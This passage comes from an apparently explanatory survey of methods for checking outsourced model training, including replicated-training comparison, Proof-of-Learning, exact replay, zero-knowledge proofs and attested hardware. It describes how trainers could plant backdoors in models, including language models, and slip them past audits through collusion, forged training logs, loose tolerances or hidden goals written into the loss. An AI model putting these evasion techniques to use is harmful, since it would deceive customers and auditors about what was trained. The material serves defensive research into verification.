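Jia and colleagues found that RTTD needs about six honest servers to classify more than 95% of servers correctly, whether there are eight servers in total or 22. Honest servers can therefore be a minority, making up only 27% of the larger group. The requirement comes mostly from the statistical test, which cannot give a low p-value when it has few distances to compare. The next table shows the lowest p-value a dishonest server could get, even if its model were far from all the honest ones.

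| Honest servers | Distances in the honest cluster | Distances tested | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |

With three or four honest servers, no dishonest server can fall below the threshold of 0.01. Five honest servers are enough in theory but allow little overlap between the two groups.

For smaller groups, the researchers replaced the test with a rule based on the median absolute deviation, as in Neural Cleanse. The rule made no mistakes with five or more servers. But the researchers chose its cut-off after seeing their own results and say it might not suit other settings.

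The customer also has to estimate the number of honest servers correctly. If they assume eight but only six are honest, RTTD looks for a cluster of 28 distances when only 15 exist between honest models. The other 13 must involve a dishonest server's model, which makes the cluster less distinct.

Collusion is a greater danger. If eight of 16 servers returned the same backdoored file, the 28 distances between their models would all be zero. That is the tightest cluster possible, so the customer would mistake the attackers for the honest group and reject the honest servers.

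RTTD can withstand a smaller group of colluders. In one experiment, three providers each trained the same short run five times, and the dishonest one returned five identical backdoored models. RTTD still identified the dishonest provider. The ten honest models formed 45 pairs, while the five backdoored ones formed only ten, too few for a cluster of the expected size. The other 50 pairs each combined an honest and a backdoored model, and their distances were fairly similar because the backdoored models were identical. RTTD succeeded because the honest pairs formed a tighter cluster than these mixed pairs.

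This arrangement would let a customer use RTTD with only three providers, if two of them are honest. Jia and colleagues warn that an attacker who anticipated the arrangement might find new ways to exploit it.

### Faults that every server shares

RTTD checks what happened during a short run, not whether the model is clean. In some of the experiments, the starting model already contained a backdoor, and the honest servers that continued its training passed the test. The servers deserved to pass, but the customer gets no warning of the backdoor. If a backdoor enters during an unchecked run, or comes with a pre-trained model the customer downloaded, all the servers carry it forward in the same way.

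The starting weights therefore matter. Training with the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues proved undetectable differs from honest training only in the random values of the fixed first layer. If a dishonest provider supplied those values, every other server could train honestly from them and comparing the results would not reveal the backdoor. Customers can prevent this by generating the starting weights themselves, which takes very little computing power.

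Zest, which uses only a model's answers, could also miss sponge poisoning. The repeated runs would still help, because they give the customer honestly trained models to compare with. The customer could count the active neurons in each returned model and look for an outlier. To check for backdoors that appear only after compression, the customer could compress all the returned models before comparing them. Jia and colleagues tested neither idea.

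### Training the reference models in-house

RTTD can also serve as a trial before the customer chooses a provider. The customer would send a practice task to several providers and hire only from those that passed. This avoids repeated checks during the real job, but assumes that a provider who was honest in the trial will stay honest.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial, run by a consumer protection authority. The authority orders a model from a provider as an ordinary customer would. It also trains its own clean and backdoored models on trusted hardware, using the same data and procedure, so it does not need other honest providers.

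The authority measures the distance from the provider's model to each of its own clean models and takes the median. If the median is above a threshold, it treats the provider's model as backdoored. It uses its own models to choose the threshold that maximizes the share of backdoored models it catches plus the share of clean models it clears.

The method targets semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a natural kind of input instead of an added mark. An attacker might train a classifier to give a chosen label to pictures of a particular landmark. Scanners that look for a small pattern are poorly suited to finding such backdoors. Berta and colleagues report that their method often separated clean and backdoored models completely. It worked most reliably when the authority ordered adversarial training, which uses slightly altered inputs to make a model harder to fool.

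The authority needs fewer than 30 reference models, while some earlier detectors that learn from example models needed more than 1,000. Each reference model takes a complete training run, so this is still far too much training for a customer who outsourced because of the cost. An authority could spread the expense over many providers by giving them all the same task, but a provider who recognised the task could train that one model honestly.

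## Proving that training followed the specification

Comparing models from several providers requires no evidence from the trainer, but it works only if enough providers are honest. A customer can instead ask the trainer to document the training run and have an auditor check the record against the specification. A dishonest trainer then has to get past the audit as well as the acceptance test on the finished model.

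### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out a basic audit of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had two uses in mind: settling who trained a stolen model, and checking work that a model's owner hands out to other people's computers. The trainer keeps a log of:

- the model's weights, saved every k updates
- the examples used in each update, in order
- a hash of those examples, which is a short fingerprint that stops the trainer from swapping them later
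- the settings, such as the learning rate and the loss function.

The auditor first checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the auditor tests whether they fit the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log. The auditor then loads the weights saved at some point, repeats the next k updates and accepts them if

distance(recomputed weights, logged weights) ≤ δ

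To save computation, the auditor repeats only the stretches of training that changed the model most in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, while a forged log is likely to contain jumps. In their experiments, one pass took 390 updates, so an auditor who repeated a single stretch of 39 updates per pass would repeat a tenth of the training.

### Why the auditor needs a tolerance

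An honest trainer and an honest auditor rarely get exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and a total of 1.01. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of threads, and different types of processor split it differently.

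These tiny differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image classifier on CIFAR10 with the same starting weights, data order and settings. They measured the resulting difference as a percentage of the distance between two models trained from different starting weights. It rose from 0.1% after one update to 95.5% after the whole run, so an auditor would learn very little from replaying an entire run. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations lowered the final figure to 57%, but slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

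The auditor therefore has to replay short stretches and set δ above the normal hardware noise. One rule of thumb in *Proof-of-Learning* sets δ to the average size of a few updates. That is loose enough that the auditor would accept a stretch in which a dishonest trainer's tampering had moved the weights by as much as a whole honest update.

### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues tried several ways to forge a log and found none that took less computation than honest training, but they could not prove that none existed. Other researchers soon described a forgery that passed the audit. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included all the designers of the original method, found that this forgery worked only when the trainer saved the weights at long intervals. The auditor can forbid such long intervals.

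Fang and colleagues' own forgeries were harder to stop than the earlier ones. They passed under different audit settings and took a fraction of the computation. The researchers attributed this partly to the audit's tolerance and partly to the rule for choosing which updates to check, because a trainer who knows the rule can influence what the auditor sees. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the check without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises its parameters.

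The forger in these studies has a finished model and wants a training log that appears to show how it was produced. A trainer with a backdoored model is in a similar position. A log that passes verification is therefore weak evidence that the delivered model came from the training the log describes.

### Exact replay

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Differences between processors affect only the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

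Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.2501 and 0.2499 round to 0.3 and 0.2 at one decimal place. To prevent such mismatches, the trainer logs which way it rounded each borderline value, and the auditor rounds the same way.

Both parties then get identical weights and can compare hashes instead of distances. They arrange the hashes of the saved weights in a tree, calculating each upper hash from the two below it. If the top hashes match, so do all the saved weights. If not, they work down the tree to the first saved version that differs, which takes ten steps for 1,024 versions. A judge can then repeat only the training between that version and the one before it to decide who is at fault.

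Srivastava and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA processor, and every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The rounding log is a larger burden because, even after compression, it took up 91 MB per update for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2. The full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 updates would produce roughly 7 terabytes of logs, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the logged values per update.

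The customer must find at least one honest auditor, and the trainer must let that auditor see the data and the weights. A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions in borderline cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because everything else still has to follow the specification, but they recommend further study.

*Verde* (2025) avoids the rounding log by using operations that give identical results on different hardware. These operations added about 60% to the computation for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. At least two servers have to run the whole job, so the total computation is more than double that of a single ordinary run.

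Exact replay requires less computation if both parties use the same type of processor. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that deterministic operations slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100 processors. The auditor's replay requires additional computation.

### Replaying a small sample on the trainer's machines

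Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the auditor's work much further in *Training Witnesses*. A checking program runs alongside training on the trainer's machines. It records fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimiser state (running figures that training carries from one update to the next). It signs each record and links it to the previous one, then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random.

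The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest model, split across two processors, took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The customer only has to check the signed records, which takes little memory.

Replaying 1% of the updates gives these chances of catching tampering.

| Altered updates | Chance of replaying at least one |
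|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Liu and Sharma almost always detected data tampering at the levels earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the tampering evenly over the training run, so the result may not hold for an attack confined to a few updates.

The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the untrusted trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, alter it undetected or copy its code for use elsewhere. They call this an engineering assumption. Their mathematical argument relies on a stronger cryptographic link, which they replaced to make the system fast.

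### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the training without repeating any of it. The trainer first publishes commitments, which fix the data and the weights without revealing them. The trainer then writes each update as a set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy those equations.

Much of a neural network's computation consists of sums of products, and a method called sumcheck lets the auditor verify a huge sum without adding it up. For example, the trainer might claim that the four values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 11.

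| Round | Trainer sends | Auditor checks | Auditor picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g(x) = 5x + 3, the sum over both values of y | g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11 | x = 4, so g = 23 |
| 2 | h(y) = 7y + 8, which is f(4, y) | h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 15 = 23 | y = 2, so h = 22 |
| End | – | f(4, 2) = 8 + 6 + 8 = 22 | – |

A trainer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false g in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the auditor picks x from a very large range, the false line will almost certainly give the wrong value at x. The trainer would then have to keep lying in the next round, and the final check would expose the error. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of terms, and a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30.

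Producing the proof is slow, although checking it is fast. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, often with numbers about 256 bits wide, while AI processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values total about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to work through the model one layer at a time.

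### How large a model the proofs can cover

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen, a proof system for image classifiers, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported much faster proofs in *zkDL*. More recent systems cover larger language models by keeping the base model fixed and proving only the training of an adapter. They include VeriLoRA, for which Xia and colleagues report figures, and the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

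| System | What it proves | Parameters in the model | Time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training the whole network | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Training the whole network | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Training an adapter | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Training an adapter | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

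Each Kaizen update used 16 images, so a single pass through the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images would need 3,125 proofs and take 48 days. VeriLoRA takes 249 seconds to prove an update, about 1,000 times as long as it takes to perform it. Proving a thousand updates would take almost three days, compared with about four minutes to run them.

The auditor does only a very small part of the computation. Kaizen's proof takes 103 milliseconds to check, no matter how many updates it covers. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked the final proof in 181 milliseconds.

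The trainer can reduce the computation needed by proving less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that prove only randomly chosen parts of the training, so catching a deviation again depends on chance. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues propose proving that the finished model is close to the optimum. How the trainer reached that model would then not matter, but the method suits problems with a single best solution better than neural networks, which usually have many good ones.

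A proof about the finished model's performance takes even less computation, but gives the customer much less assurance. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. They estimate from separate measurements of the main operations that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

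Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training in their title, but they deliberately leave the training steps out of it. It is in effect an acceptance test for someone who is not allowed to see the weights. A customer who receives the weights can run the same test directly. A backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test.

These proofs also use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, instead of the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proofs therefore verify a different calculation from the one the processors performed. This matters to a regulator who wants to know what happened in a particular data centre. A customer could avoid the problem by accepting the fixed-point model that the proof covers, if it is accurate enough.

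Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for much larger models that would check the floating-point results themselves. They estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs. They have not measured this cost, as they expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems.

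The customer mainly has to trust the cryptography. Someone must also translate the specification into equations correctly, because the proof covers only what the equations express.

### Training inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The customer and the trainer agree on a training program and calculate its hash. When the trainer starts the program, the processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. Before trusting the output, the customer checks the signature and compares the signed hash with the agreed one. This procedure, called attestation, takes almost no computing power and does not itself limit the size of the model.

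On the recent machines described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the customer receives one report on the central processor's protected area and another on the graphics processor. The graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after both reports have been validated. The hardware encrypts the links between the processors.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's earlier H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between graphics processors, so secure traffic between them had to go through the host computer. Encrypted transfers and an extra delay each time the graphics processor started an operation caused most of the slowdown. Training on several processors would probably slow down more than a job that fits on one, because the processors exchange a lot of data.

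In their work on replicated training, Jia and colleagues said secure enclaves add prohibitive overhead, while Xia and colleagues describe them as fast. They may disagree because they have different hardware in mind. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most enclaves still run on CPUs, where training a large model is often impractical.

That paper therefore keeps only the critical parts inside the protected area, including the random numbers and the model's current weights. An ordinary graphics processor calculates the gradients, and the protected program recomputes a random sample of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead runs fine-tuning at full speed on ordinary hardware and keeps a record of commitments. A protected program later rechecks the parts the customer selects.

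All these designs require customers to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area. The trainer usually controls the machine and has plenty of time to attack it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one graphics processor.

### What customers can buy

Customers can already rent attested hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were the only providers offering H100s in production with the protection switched on. A customer would run their own training program on such a machine, so this option suits customers who lack computing power better than those who lack expertise.

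In 2026, a customer can rent attested hardware but probably cannot order a model with a full cryptographic proof of training as a standard product. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes work on zero-knowledge proofs of training as starting to produce formal definitions and prototypes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in the same month that there was no technical way to check trainers' claims about the largest models. Liu and Sharma have opened a public website where developers can register certified runs, but it is meant to make research reproducible.

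### What a valid proof establishes

A complete proof of training shows that the delivered weights are the result of running a particular procedure on particular inputs:

final weights = Train(starting weights, data, order, loss function, settings, random numbers)

It can expose tampering only with the items that the specification fixes.

| Item fixed in advance | Tampering that the audit could then expose |
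|---|---|
| Examples and labels | Adding pictures with a trigger, as in BadNets |
| Loss function | Adding an energy term, as in sponge poisoning |
| Learning rate and number of updates | Training with other settings or stopping early |
| Order of the examples | Choosing an order that favours a hidden goal |
| Starting weights and random numbers | Hiding a backdoor in values that look random |

The order of the training examples is easy to overlook, but Jia and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a trainer can plant a backdoor just by changing it. Random numbers need the same care, because they can hide the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A customer can close this gap by supplying the seed from which the software generates all its random numbers.

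Changing the training objective changes the parameter updates. Suppose the ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.20 for some parameter and the learning rate is 0.1, so an honest update lowers the parameter by 0.020. If an added energy term reduces the gradient to 0.15, the parameter falls by only 0.015. Exact replay would reveal the difference, and the trainer could not produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that the update followed the specification, but a Proof-of-Learning auditor might attribute the difference to hardware noise.

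The customer also has to check that the file they receive is the one the proof covers. SkipSponge changes a model after training, so the record of an honest run could accompany an altered file. Comparing the file's hash with the last entry in the record would reveal the change.

None of this shows that the agreed inputs were harmless. If the customer collected pictures from the internet and some already contained a trigger, a valid proof confirms that the trainer used them. If fine-tuning started from a backdoored model, the proof covers only the later updates. Compromised training code can also pass if the agreed program includes it, because an attested processor would report the expected hash.

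Customers who outsource because they lack expertise may also need the trainer to write the specification. The trainer could then include a hidden goal in the agreed loss function, and the proof would confirm that the trainer optimised that function. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure. The customer can therefore have an independent expert read the procedure, although a trainer who regards it as a trade secret may refuse to disclose it.

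A proof makes the energy reading easier to interpret. If the specification and its inputs are sound, the delivered model was honestly trained, so the customer no longer needs a separate clean reference model to check whether the trainer inflated the model's energy use. The customer still needs the acceptance test, because honest training can produce an inaccurate or wasteful model.
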